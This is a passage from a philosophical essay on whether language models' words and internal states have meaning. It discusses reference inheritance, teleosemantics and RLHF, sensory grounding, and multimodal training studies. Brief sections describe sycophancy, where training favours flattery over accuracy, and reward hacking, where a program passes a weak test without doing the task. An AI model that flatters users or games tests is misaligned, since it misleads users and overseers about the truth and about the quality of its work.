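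The single exchange with GPT-4 is weak evidence that the model intended to refer to Robespierre in particular. It may have generated details that fitted several revolutionaries, without settling on one unless someone asked. Researchers could repeat the task many times and ask for the person's identity at different points. They could also look for a representation of Robespierre in the network before it writes the first fact, and test whether changing that representation changes the facts that follow. A positive result would show that the model had settled on him, though whether that counts as an intention would depend on one's theory of intention.

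### Circumventing the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models benefit from the connection between people's words and the world, but they conclude that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world, which look like this in simplified form:

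Person: H → C → Pred(W)

Model: H → C′ → O → Pred(W)

H is the person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. C is text that people have written, C′ is text in the form of tokens, O is the model's output, and Pred(W) is the set of propositions about possible states of the world, W. On the first route, the person reads some text and interprets it. On the second, the person writes a prompt and interprets the model's output.

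Floridi and colleagues count the model's answer as sound if it contains only propositions that the first route would also support:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Suppose someone asks what photosynthesis requires, and reliable texts say light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because the texts do not support "soil". Floridi and colleagues argue that models give sound answers only because their training text reflects what people have learned through perception, action and taking responsibility for their claims. They write that "inheritance is not possession". A person also has a direct connection, H → W, through experience, which the model's route lacks.

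The diagram illustrates Floridi and colleagues' position but does not prove it, because it puts experience only on the human side and makes interpreting the output a human act, which are two of the main points in dispute. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, Luke's message is about Peano even if nobody reads it, and a model's sentence might be too. Floridi and colleagues also count reading what other people have written as one way to become connected to Paris. If a person who has never been there can refer to Paris after reading about it, the text has passed on a connection to the city, and the question is what the person contributes that a model cannot. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have experience of the world and can be held responsible for what they say. Both may well be necessary for understanding a sentence, but the photocopier example suggests that producing a meaningful one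 requires less.

### What a model would inherit

If a model's words inherit their reference from people's words, its sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is about Paris, and is true or false depending on the facts. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be a false statement about Peano, not just a string that readers treat as one. The model's words would then have more meaning than the description of models as stochastic parrots allows.

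The argument works best for names and for words for kinds, such as "water". The word "democracy" also has a long history, but people had no single thing to point to when they introduced it. Koch argues that reference extends to many terms besides names, but to show that a model inherits the reference of these terms, one would still need to explain what fixes it for each type of word.

Inheriting meaning from people's words would not give a model understanding, as Lederman and Mahowald say explicitly. A photocopier understands nothing, but its copies still have meaning. Inheritance also would not show that anything inside the model represents Paris. The electrical signals in a photocopier help to reproduce the word "Shakespeare", but we can explain why the copy refers to the poet without treating those signals as representations of him. Similarly, the word "Paris" in a model's output could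 refer to the city whatever the model's embedding for that word represented, if anything.

Harnad would therefore still have reason to be dissatisfied. In response to his comparison with a book, an externalist can say that the book's sentences keep their meaning when nobody is reading them, because of how people wrote them. But Harnad was asking about minds, and a book has no thoughts. To argue that a model's internal states inherit meaning as well as its output, an externalist would have to explain what makes a particular pattern of activations represent Paris.

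## Does human feedback connect a model's internal states to the world?

Nobody means anything by a pattern of activations in a network, so a theory of what the pattern represents cannot appeal to a speaker's intentions. The best-developed theories that avoid this appeal belong to teleosemantics. They hold that if selection gave a state the function of carrying information about something, the state represents that thing. "Function" is meant in the biological sense. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of the pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin. Philosophers developed these theories with animals in mind, but Coelho Mollo and Millière apply them to language models and conclude that feedback from human raters can give a model's internal states intrinsic meaning even if the model receives only text.

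### How a state can be wrong

Edge-detecting cells in the mammalian visual cortex carry information about edges because edges normally cause them to fire. But every effect carries information about its cause, and most effects represent nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add that an internal state represents something only if the system uses the information it carries, for instance to find food.

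Even this is not enough, because a representation can be wrong. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, three black discs with missing wedges make people see the edges of a white triangle that isn't there. The edge cells may fire too. If they represented whatever made them fire, they would correctly represent the discs, and they could never misrepresent anything.

Selection supplies the missing standard for when a state is in error. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because pumping kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that thumps without pumping is faulty. Similarly, mammals have edge cells because responding to edges helped earlier mammals. Detecting edges is the cells' function, so they are in error when they fire at Kanizsa's discs. A state can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time.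 An animal's alarm still represents predators if it usually responds to harmless shadows, because an animal that flees too often may survive longer than one that misses a single hawk.

### Two conditions for a language model

The final version of "The Vector Grounding Problem", which Coelho Mollo and Millière published in February 2026, sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must have the right causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

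A language model is causally linked to the world through human writers, whose text affects its weights. Even word order preserves some information about the world, since people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have also never been near enriched uranium, but they can have thoughts about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as a further link in this chain of communication. In their 2026 retrospective on the Brains Blog, they acknowledge that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends entirely on people's contact with the world.

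The selection condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction seems to reward a network only for matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly that a model can meet it through post-training. When developers reward a model for accurate answers, an answer's success depends on the facts, so training can favour internal states because they carry information about those facts.

The tentative argument is that next-token prediction alone may sometimes do the same. There are usually many more descriptions than situations. Suppose that two chess players each make three moves, and that none of the six interferes with another. White can play its three in six orders and so can Black, which makes 36 different records of the same final position. A network could memorise what tends to follow each record, but it would need far less capacity if it worked out the position and predicted from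 that. Training therefore favours tracking the position, and the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board suggest that networks do learn to track it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the tentative argument to hold only in limited domains, such as board games, which have a fixed set of pieces and strict rules that most text lacks. They also suggest that something like selection could happen within a single prompt. For example, a user might list some colour words with their numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour. Some small transformers learn to run a kind of learning algorithm while they process such examples, and this might favour activations that track colours. This seems the weakest part of the case because, unlike edge cells, the activations do not persist because they succeeded, and the prompt usually contains no feedback on the model's answer.

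### One comparison, step by step

Suppose that developers ask a model for the capital of Australia and it produces two answers, "Canberra" and "Sydney". RLHF would use them as follows:

1. A human rater compares the answers and prefers "Canberra".
2. The developers collect many thousands of such choices and use them to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Its training makes the scores fit the raters' choices according to the formula below.
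3. The language model answers more questions, and the reward model scores the answers in place of a person.
4. An algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If "Canberra" scores 2 and "Sydney" scores −1, the formula gives a probability of about 95% that a rater will prefer "Canberra". Coelho Mollo and Millière's own example uses direct preference optimisation, a related method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

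Now suppose that two patterns of activation compete inside the network, though real networks are rarely this simple. One carries information about where a country's government sits and makes "Canberra" more probable. The other carries information about which city people mention most often with the country and makes "Sydney" more probable. The update strengthens the influence of the government pattern and weakens that of the other. If this happens across many questions, the government pattern is in the network partly because it carries information about capitals. According to the theory, this gives it the function of carrying that information. If it later picks out the wrong city for Kazakhstan, it misrepresents Kazakhstan's capital, whether or not anybody notices.

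The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that base models are already impressive, so it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as training on human feedback determined whether a model's states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its states have content, since some very simple animals have states with content. This is right, but part of the oddity remains. The government pattern probably existed before post-training, with much the same causes and effects. On the main argument alone, it went from representing nothing to representing capitals when its influence increased. Biology does offer a parallel. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any animal fly, and they gained the new function without having to be new structures.

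### When the rater is wrong

Suppose instead that the rater believes Sydney is the capital and prefers the second answer. The update then strengthens the fame pattern. A state's function depends on what explains its survival over the whole of training, so one mistake doesn't matter much, but the distribution of mistakes does.

Raters might judge 1,000 comparisons about capitals and get 950 right. If the 50 mistakes are random slips, a network cannot predict them from the questions and can do no better than to track the real capitals. If all 50 concern countries like Australia, where another city is more famous than the capital, a network can match the raters on all 1,000 by tracking what they believe. Training then favours an internal state that tracks the raters' beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

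In the other 950 cases, the capital and the approved answer are the same, so training could be said to have selected the state for tracking either. Teleosemantics faced this difficulty long before language models. A frog's visual system responds to small pellets as well as flies, and nearly all the small dark moving things its ancestors encountered were flies. Buckner argues that theories based on an agent's history face a persistent tension between assigning a state one definite content and allowing it to be wrong. If the model's state represents "whatever raters approve", it was correct about Sydney. To say it was wrong, we need a reason to think it represents the capital instead.

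There is reason to think feedback connects a model's internal states to the world when raters check the facts. If they approved "Canberra" because they looked it up and found that it is the capital of Australia, that fact helps explain why the state behind the answer survived training. This explanation fails when raters judge answers by confidence or tone. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges rank answers only by how true they are, and a footnote restricts the conclusion to domains in which training emphasised accuracy. The theory should therefore lead us to expect that what a model's states represent depends on how carefully a company collected its feedback.

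The clearest sign that training can reward approval over truth is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues (2026) are among those who treat it as a known failure of RLHF. Even a slight preference among raters can grow in training. If RLHF reached its mathematical optimum, the new probability of an answer y would be

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

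where r(y) is its score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the old behaviour. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The scores then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the model used to give the two answers equally often, it will now give the agreeable one about 88% of the time.

However, human feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, found that a model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then somewhat increased some forms of sycophancy. When they generated several answers and kept the one scored highest by the preference model used in that training, some forms decreased substantially. Perez and colleagues (2022) had not found that RLHF made models more sycophantic. Some of the tendency may come from the training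 text, in which people often agree with each other.

A sycophantic answer also doesn't show what the model's states are about. The model may have one state that represents Canberra as the capital and another that represents the user's opinion, and the second may determine what it prints. If a state does track approval, it is still about something outside the text, because raters and their opinions are part of the world. The model would then have referential grounding, but the state would be about people's opinions of capitals.

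In their retrospective, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have partly "alien" contents, which do not line up with human concepts. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, for example, training may select for something like what a rater with a few minutes and a search engine would accept, rather than for the capital itself or simple approval. People have no ordinary word for this, so "the model represents the capital of Australia" might be only a rough translation of what the model's state represents.

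### Results that no rater judges

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on results that a computer can check. For example, a model writes several programs to sort a list of numbers. A computer runs each one on test lists, and the model receives a reward for each program that returns the numbers in order. In mathematics, the model writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies that every step follows the rules.

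When a model is trained on whether its programs pass tests, the reward doesn't depend on what any rater believes. A faulty program would fail the tests even if everybody thought it worked. It is therefore much less plausible here that the model's states represent only what people approve of. This training also goes beyond form by Bender and Koller's standard, because the reward depends on what the programs do when they run.

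The model may instead be learning only to pass the tests, because whatever passes them is rewarded. If the only test of a function for doubling numbers is that it turns 7 into 14, a program that always returns 14 will pass. Adding tests that the model cannot see makes such tricks less useful. A proof checker leaves hardly any room for them, but somebody still has to state the theorem in the formal language, and the checker cannot verify that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

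The larger limitation is that checkable rewards work best for programs and mathematics, where relations among symbols already came closest to fixing meaning. A compiler won't reject a program for calling Sydney the capital of Australia. To check that answer automatically, developers need a list of capitals, so the check again depends on the people who compiled the list. Checkable rewards therefore do most for the words whose reference was least in doubt, although they do give a model's internal states about programs a standard of success that doesn't depend on a reader.

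It can also be unclear which part of a system has the content. A system might write a program, run it, save the result to a file and use it an hour later. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, to one component or to the whole loop over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

### Is feedback only more human judgement?

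A natural objection is that a rater is just another interpreter. Harnad wanted meaning that did not depend on outsiders' minds, and RLHF seems to put those minds into the training. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on the retrospective by Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that keeps a quantity such as temperature steady. Engineers also tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success in both cases.

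Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer the first part by separating how a state got its meaning from whether it has any. Shepherds bred sheepdogs by keeping the dogs whose work they approved of, so human judgement shaped the dogs' brains. But what a dog sees when it looks at a sheep does not depend on the shepherd's interpretation. Likewise, a rater's choices could help give a state its function, and the state would keep that function after the rating ended.

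The consistent reply is that the controller may not differ in kind from the language model. If engineers kept a design because one of its states carried information about temperature, that state may represent temperature in a minimal way. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with such content understands anything or has a mind. Anyone who finds it absurd that a thermostat represents anything has a reason to reject teleosemantics altogether, or to require more than the two conditions.

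### Does training select, or only adjust?

Natural selection works on a varied population, in which some frogs catch more flies and leave more offspring. In an ordinary training step, an algorithm calculates how each weight in a single network contributed to the error and adjusts them all, so one might say that no selection takes place.

Most teleosemantic theories define selection more loosely. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* allows for natural selection or selection "by some other similar process", and many philosophers count learning. These theories require that a state persist because of the information it carries, which can happen when training adjusts a single network. Reinforcement learning also resembles natural selection more closely than next-token prediction does, because the model produces varied answers and the successful ones become more common. Even Cojocariu, who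 rejects the conclusion, accepts that training involves genuine selection.

By-products are a more serious problem. A pattern might survive training because it shares weights with a useful one, just as the heart's thump survived along with its pumping. Rewarding accuracy therefore does not show that any particular state has the function of tracking capitals. That would require finding the state and showing that its information about capitals affected the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument makes it plausible that some states meet this condition, but it does not identify them.

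### Duplicates without a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a network that had a trained model's weights by pure chance would be like Davidson's Swampman, because nothing in its past would determine which of its outputs counted as successes. But they add that even brief further training would begin to give it functions.

They also discuss a less extreme case, in which one model goes through pre-training and post-training, while another goes only through pre-training but ends up with the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. If next-token prediction can ground some states, the second model has the contents that come from pre-training but lacks the ones that post-training gave the first. The two models have the same activations and give the same answers, but some of their states differ in content.

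It follows that nobody could discover everything a model represents by examining its weights and behaviour alone. Some will conclude that the content explains nothing, since the weights are enough to explain what the model prints. A defender can reply that history explains why the network has those weights and which outputs are errors. We have similar grounds for saying that a heart is for pumping. The reply is reasonable, but many people have the intuition that an exact copy of a thinking person would think, and the theory gives them no reason to drop it. The problem matters little for AI in practice, because developers copy weights from trained models, and the copies exist because of the original's training.

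### Contact with the world

Cojocariu accepts the causal chain and the selection but denies that they amount to grounding, which he thinks organisms achieve by living in the world. A cat tracks a mouse's position and speed without any language. A child who learns the word "cat" has already seen, heard and touched cats, so the word attaches to an existing connection. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by describing creatures that had such a connection, so it cannot show that a system without one is grounded.

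In the frog's case, Cojocariu says, the world does the selecting, based on whether that same frog eats and survives. Training a language model instead works on text, with the text's adequacy as the standard, and the raters are the ones connected to the world. Through RLHF, the model receives only a numerical score for how good a piece of text was.

The argument that feedback reaches the model only as a number is weaker than it seems. Natural selection shapes a frog's fly detector through a similarly thin signal, the number of offspring the frog leaves, which doesn't describe flies either. A better argument concerns the system in use. The frog's detector fires when a fly is in front of the frog and stops when the fly goes, but nothing similar connects a text-only model's state for "fire" to a fire. In Cojocariu's terms, the model has causal ancestry but no causal coupling.

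Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they would suffocate. Until text by the settlers enters its training data, the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about the world and not with the world itself.

The example shows that the model's information is out of date, but out-of-date information is still about something. A settler who slept through the journey and woke up believing he was on Earth would give the same bad advice, and his thoughts about the air outside would still mean something, even though they were false. The model may not need new training, since telling a current assistant in the prompt that it is on Mars would very probably be enough to change its advice. Cojocariu could fairly say that this supports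 his point, because the correction also comes through text.

Requiring direct contact for every state would rule out too much, including people's thoughts about enriched uranium. Cojocariu can reply that people who read about uranium have already encountered other things in the world, while the model has encountered none. The difference is real, but the reply also needs an argument that later links count only if the system has some direct links of its own. Cojocariu argues that words have to attach to experience in a fixed order of development, which a model trained on text cannot enter halfway through. On that view, a network could meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions and remain ungrounded, because grounding includes having experiences. Harnad did not include that requirement when he described the problem in 1990.

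## Does meaning require senses or a body?

Cojocariu's child has already seen and touched cats when she learns the word "cat". In Harnad's 1990 proposal, a system similarly gets its first words by learning to sort and name what its senses detect.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

A person looking at two horses can tell them apart and judge how alike they are, which Harnad calls discrimination. The person can also recognise that both are horses and not donkeys, which he calls identification. He thinks the two abilities need different internal representations.

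Harnad proposes that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. The system compares two horses by superimposing their icons and registering how much they differ. But icons are of little use for identification, because there are too many of them (a horse casts a different shape from every angle) and they blend into one another. The system therefore also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from anything it might confuse with them. Harnad thinks people learn most of these features from experience, and he suggests that a neural network could learn them too if it received icons and feedback on their correct names.

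Once a system can identify horses and stripes, it can learn other words from descriptions. If someone explains that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the system can recognise the first zebra it sees. The features used to identify something may also be provisional. People who identify gold as a shiny yellow metal can look for better features after they come across fool's gold, and they can keep using "gold" for the substance they had been trying to identify.

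### How many words need the senses?

Harnad and several colleagues later used dictionaries to estimate how many words a learner must learn by some means other than definitions. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) turned four English dictionaries into networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines.

In a toy dictionary, "large" means "not small", "small" means "not large" and "tiny" means "very small". No definition uses "tiny", so a learner can leave it until last. "Large" and "small" form a circle, so the learner has to know one of them already. Anyone who knows "small", "not" and "very" can work out "large" and "tiny". In a full dictionary, the learner has to already know at least one word from every such circle.

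The researchers first removed words that no definition uses, then words used only in the definitions of removed words, and so on. They call what remains the Kernel. They then searched the Kernel for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
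| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

In each dictionary, the smallest set of words that can define all the others contains between 1% and 2% of the words. Each dictionary has a huge number of sets of this size. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are close approximations, because finding the exact minimum takes too long. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meaning of each word and treated definitions as unordered lists of words, without grammar.

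The figures of a few hundred words are probably too low for a real learner, because they assume that anyone who knows all the words in a definition knows the word it defines. If a dictionary defines an apple as a round, red fruit, a learner who knows "round", "red" and "fruit" still can't tell an apple from a cherry.

The words in these sets are also slightly awkward for Harnad's theory. At least half of each set comes from the Core, a large group of interconnected words within the Kernel. People learn Core words early and use them often, but these words are less concrete than the rest of the Kernel, whereas one might expect the sets to consist of names for things people can see and touch. The researchers think people can learn some fairly abstract words from examples, such as when somebody points out cases of misfortune and good fortune. This is plausible, but learning words this way requires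 more than a detector for features like stripes.

The study shows that definitions alone are not enough, but it doesn't test whether the missing words have to come from the senses. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume from the start that they do. They add an estimate of how large Bender's "toe hold" might have to be if Harnad is right.

### What Harnad says about language models

In *Language writ large*, a published conversation with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) says plainly that language models do not understand. He admits that their abilities surprise him, and suggests that they do so well partly because very large amounts of text contain regularities, perhaps including constraints on what people can think. But he thinks these regularities only restrict what a model prints, and cannot connect its words to anything but other words.

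Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from learning to recognise and deal with things, from indirect grounding, which comes from verbal descriptions. He says a language model has neither, even though its training text is full of verbal descriptions, because a description helps only a learner who already knows what the words in it refer to. The source of the description doesn't need grounding, so a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a person, a book or a language model. Harnad therefore accepts that models can ground new words for their users, although they have no grounding themselves.

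Harnad also separates two versions of Alan Turing's test. A machine passes T2 if nobody can tell its use of language from a person's in an exchange of text. To pass T3, it must be a robot whose dealings with objects are also indistinguishable from a person's, with its words connected to those abilities. Harnad argues that Searle's Chinese room works against T2, because Searle could run the whole program himself without understanding Chinese, but not against T3. A program can run on any suitable hardware, including a man with a rulebook, but seeing and grasping are physical processes, so a man following the rules would not be doing everything the robot does. Searle, by contrast, thought that adding a camera and a robot body would only give him more symbols.

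In December 2025, Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* applied the distinction to Floridi and colleagues' claim that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem. Harnad agrees that models lack grounding but calls what they do "cheating", because they pass T2 with the help of a superhuman collection of crib notes, text written by people whose words are grounded. He thinks Turing would have dismissed this if he had considered it. He also objects that the arrow from a person to the world in Floridi and colleagues' diagram stands only for experience of the world. He thinks grounding requires the ability to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating an apple and leaving a poisonous berry alone. In 1990 he set motor skills aside in a footnote, while saying they were no doubt as important as perception, but he now calls them critical.

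The charge of cheating is fair if the test is meant to show how people are able to use language, since nobody learns to talk by reading trillions of words. It is less convincing as an argument about meaning. A student who copies from crib notes has cheated but may also have learned something from them. Whether a model has also learned something from its text depends on what is inside it.

### Could anything think without senses?

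Philosophers disagreed about whether thought depends on the senses long before computers existed. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, while Descartes held that the pure intellect can think independently of the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sees this dispute as the source of a common argument about AI: language models have no senses, genuine thought requires having had senses, and so language models do not think. He argues against the second premise.

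Chalmers's main example is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, in which a man is created fully formed and floats in the air with his sight covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna argued that the man would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Since this seems conceivable, he argues that it is possible unless someone finds a hidden fact about thinking that rules it out.

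Chalmers considers several possible reasons why meaning might require senses or a body. One is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. He accepts this for "red" but finds it implausible for "two", and says that studies of people's mathematical concepts mostly support him. Another is that all thoughts depend on relations to the environment. He thinks Putnam's Twin Earth example makes this plausible for "water" but gives no reason to believe it of "two plus two is four".

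A pure thinker, which has no senses, could think about numbers, logic and itself, and could suppose that something causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", and it could not think about water or Barack Obama, because it has no connection to either. Chalmers then imagines a pure thinker that can receive and produce text, which makes it much more like a language model. He argues that it could come to think about Obama by reading about him, as people do with public figures they have never met, but would still understand "red" only partly.

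Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think, and he describes his case as an overview more than a decisive argument. His case is weakest on how a pure thinker's concepts get their content. He assumes that concepts such as "cause" and "object" get it largely from their internal roles. Newman's objection is that internal relations fit any collection with enough things in it, so someone who accepts it will ask what makes the thinker's idea of a cause an idea of causation. This is less of a problem for ideas of numbers than for ideas of causes. The prime number example is therefore good evidence that some thought needs no senses, but it leaves out much of what people talk about.

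### What people born blind know about appearance

Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. But many people are blind from birth, and they learn about colours mainly from what others say.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 congenitally blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

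The pattern of disagreements between blind and sighted participants suggested that blind participants were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they tended to treat bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. If they had instead been remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on the features that people find easiest to describe. But the two groups disagreed most about colour, which sighted people found the easiest to put into words.

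In a later study, *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim and other colleagues asked blind and sighted adults why things have the colours they do. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about objects the researchers had invented.

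Blind and sighted people may store some knowledge of colour in the same way. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang and colleagues (2020) scanned blind and sighted people while they thought about the colours of fruits and vegetables. Activity in part of the left temporal lobe reflected this knowledge in both groups. In sighted people, activity in areas involved in seeing colour also reflected it.

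These studies support Chalmers's view that someone can know a good deal about colour without seeing it. They also fit Harnad's theory, because blind people can touch, hear and move, and so have plenty of directly grounded words from which to learn others. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues treat new sensations as a special case that words cannot convey. The studies show that people can do without one sense, but not that a learner could do without all of them.

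Xie and Alanwar compare a language model to a person born blind, because both learn about appearances from language. But the two may learn differently. A model has been trained on thousands of sentences like "elephants are grey" and will rarely get such a fact wrong, while Kim and colleagues' blind participants were better at explaining colours than at reporting them. The participants succeeded by reasoning about animals and objects, so we can't infer from their success whether a model does the same or repeats its training text.

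### Asking models what things look and feel like

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2024), Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were, giving them only text, such as the numerical code for a colour. The models' ratings correlated with people's for pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. Mapping the ratings recovered the colour wheel and a spiral of pitches in which notes an octave apart are close together. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but this did not reliably improve its judgements about vision.

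Marjieh and colleagues reasonably treat the correlations as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. A model might have worked out the colour wheel from scattered remarks about colours or learned it from web pages about graphic design, but either way the information was in the text.

A broader comparison gave less favourable results. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales have little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is or how early people learn it. Others measure how strongly people experience something through each of the senses, or through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on the first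 kind of scale, less closely on the sensory scales and least closely on the action scales. For example, a model might match people's ratings of how pleasant the word "flower" is, but not their ratings of how strongly they experience a flower through smell.

The researchers also compared models trained with and without images. Those trained with images matched people's ratings more closely on scales related to vision. We would expect this if the images caused the improvement, but the models also differed in other ways, and companies rarely publish enough about their training to rule out those differences as the cause. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

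The ratings are also an indirect measure of meaning. A person born without a sense of smell would presumably rate "flower" differently from other people, but the word would still refer to flowers. Xu and colleagues found that text leaves out some of what people associate with words, especially about movement, which supports the view that models have an incomplete grasp of many concepts. This finding cannot show that the models' words lack reference, because the scales measure how people experience things, not which things the words refer to.

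### How models learn from captioned pictures

There are two common ways to train a model on images and text together. CLIP uses the first, called contrastive training. One network turns each picture into a vector and another does the same for each caption. Training takes a batch of captioned pictures and makes each picture's vector more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the probability the system assigns to the right caption is

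P(caption i | picture i) = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the system favours the closest match. Suppose a batch contains pictures of a dog, a boat and a crib, and τ is 0.1. Before training, the dog picture might have a similarity of 0.3 with all three captions, so each gets a probability of one third. If training changes the similarities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the right caption gets about 94%. The system also does this in the other direction, finding the right picture for each caption. (The numbers are invented.)

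The second method feeds pictures into a language model. An image network divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network then converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model learns to predict text that follows the picture, much as it predicts text that follows other text.

Both methods face an objection that Coelho Mollo and Millière make to sensorimotor grounding, including Harnad's version. They argue that linking the vector for the word "dog" to the vector for a picture of a dog does not make either vector about dogs. Chalmers describes a related puzzle. A program can write out an image file as text, and a sufficiently powerful text-only model might process that text as well as an image model processes the image. It would then be odd if only one of the two models had sensory concepts. Chalmers leaves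 the puzzle open but leans towards saying that a text-only model that can do this has a kind of sense.

The objection is right that the link between the two vectors is not enough by itself to produce meaning. But light from a particular dog caused the pattern in the camera, whether or not anybody wrote about the dog, so the picture's vector can carry information about dogs that does not come from anyone's description. If training also keeps that vector because it carries this information, the vector may meet the conditions that teleosemantics sets. The system still depends partly on people's descriptions, because training rewards it for matching pictures to their captions. If people habitually labelled photographs of wolves "dog", the system would learn to do the same.

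### One child's view, and the inside of a network

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, far more than a child receives. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used only 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a model by the contrastive method on about 600,000 frames paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances that the child had heard.

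In the main test, the model received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the right picture out of four. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and scored not far below CLIP. Its score fell to about 35% on pictures of objects from outside the child's home, shown against a plain background. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of frames and utterances before training, the model learned little.

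The result is strong evidence that a general method can connect some words to the right objects without any built-in knowledge of language. The model learned from ordinary data, in which parents don't describe everything a child sees and often talk about things that are out of sight. But the test used only 22 words, mostly for visible things, and the low score on unfamiliar pictures suggests that the model's categories were narrow. The model also received transcribed words and only watched, while the child could reach for the ball and hear someone respond. It learned to identify some objects, which is part of what grounding requires by Harnad's standard, but it did not learn to act on them.

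Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for where in a network such links form. They used transcripts of conversations with children that include notes on the surroundings, such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for when it appears in a note and one for when someone says it, so the network started with no connection between the "book" in a note and the "book" in conversation.

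After training, the researchers tested whether a note containing "book" made the spoken "book" easier to predict than a note containing something else, such as "toy". Their measure is an average, over contexts c and over other nouns u, of

log P(spoken v | c, note mentions v) − log P(spoken v | c, note mentions u)

If the matching note gave the spoken word a probability of 0.20 and the other note gave it 0.02, the difference would be about 2.3. Wu and colleagues found a positive difference that counts of how often the tokens occur together could not fully explain. The link formed mostly in the middle layers and relied on a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In one example, a note about painting a horse preceded the words "my favorite animal is the", and a single head carried information from the horse in the note to the position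 where the network predicted the next word. A newer kind of network called Mamba-2 learned similar links, but an older kind, the LSTM, did not. An LSTM compresses all earlier text into one running summary, so it cannot retrieve the word "horse" directly from the note.

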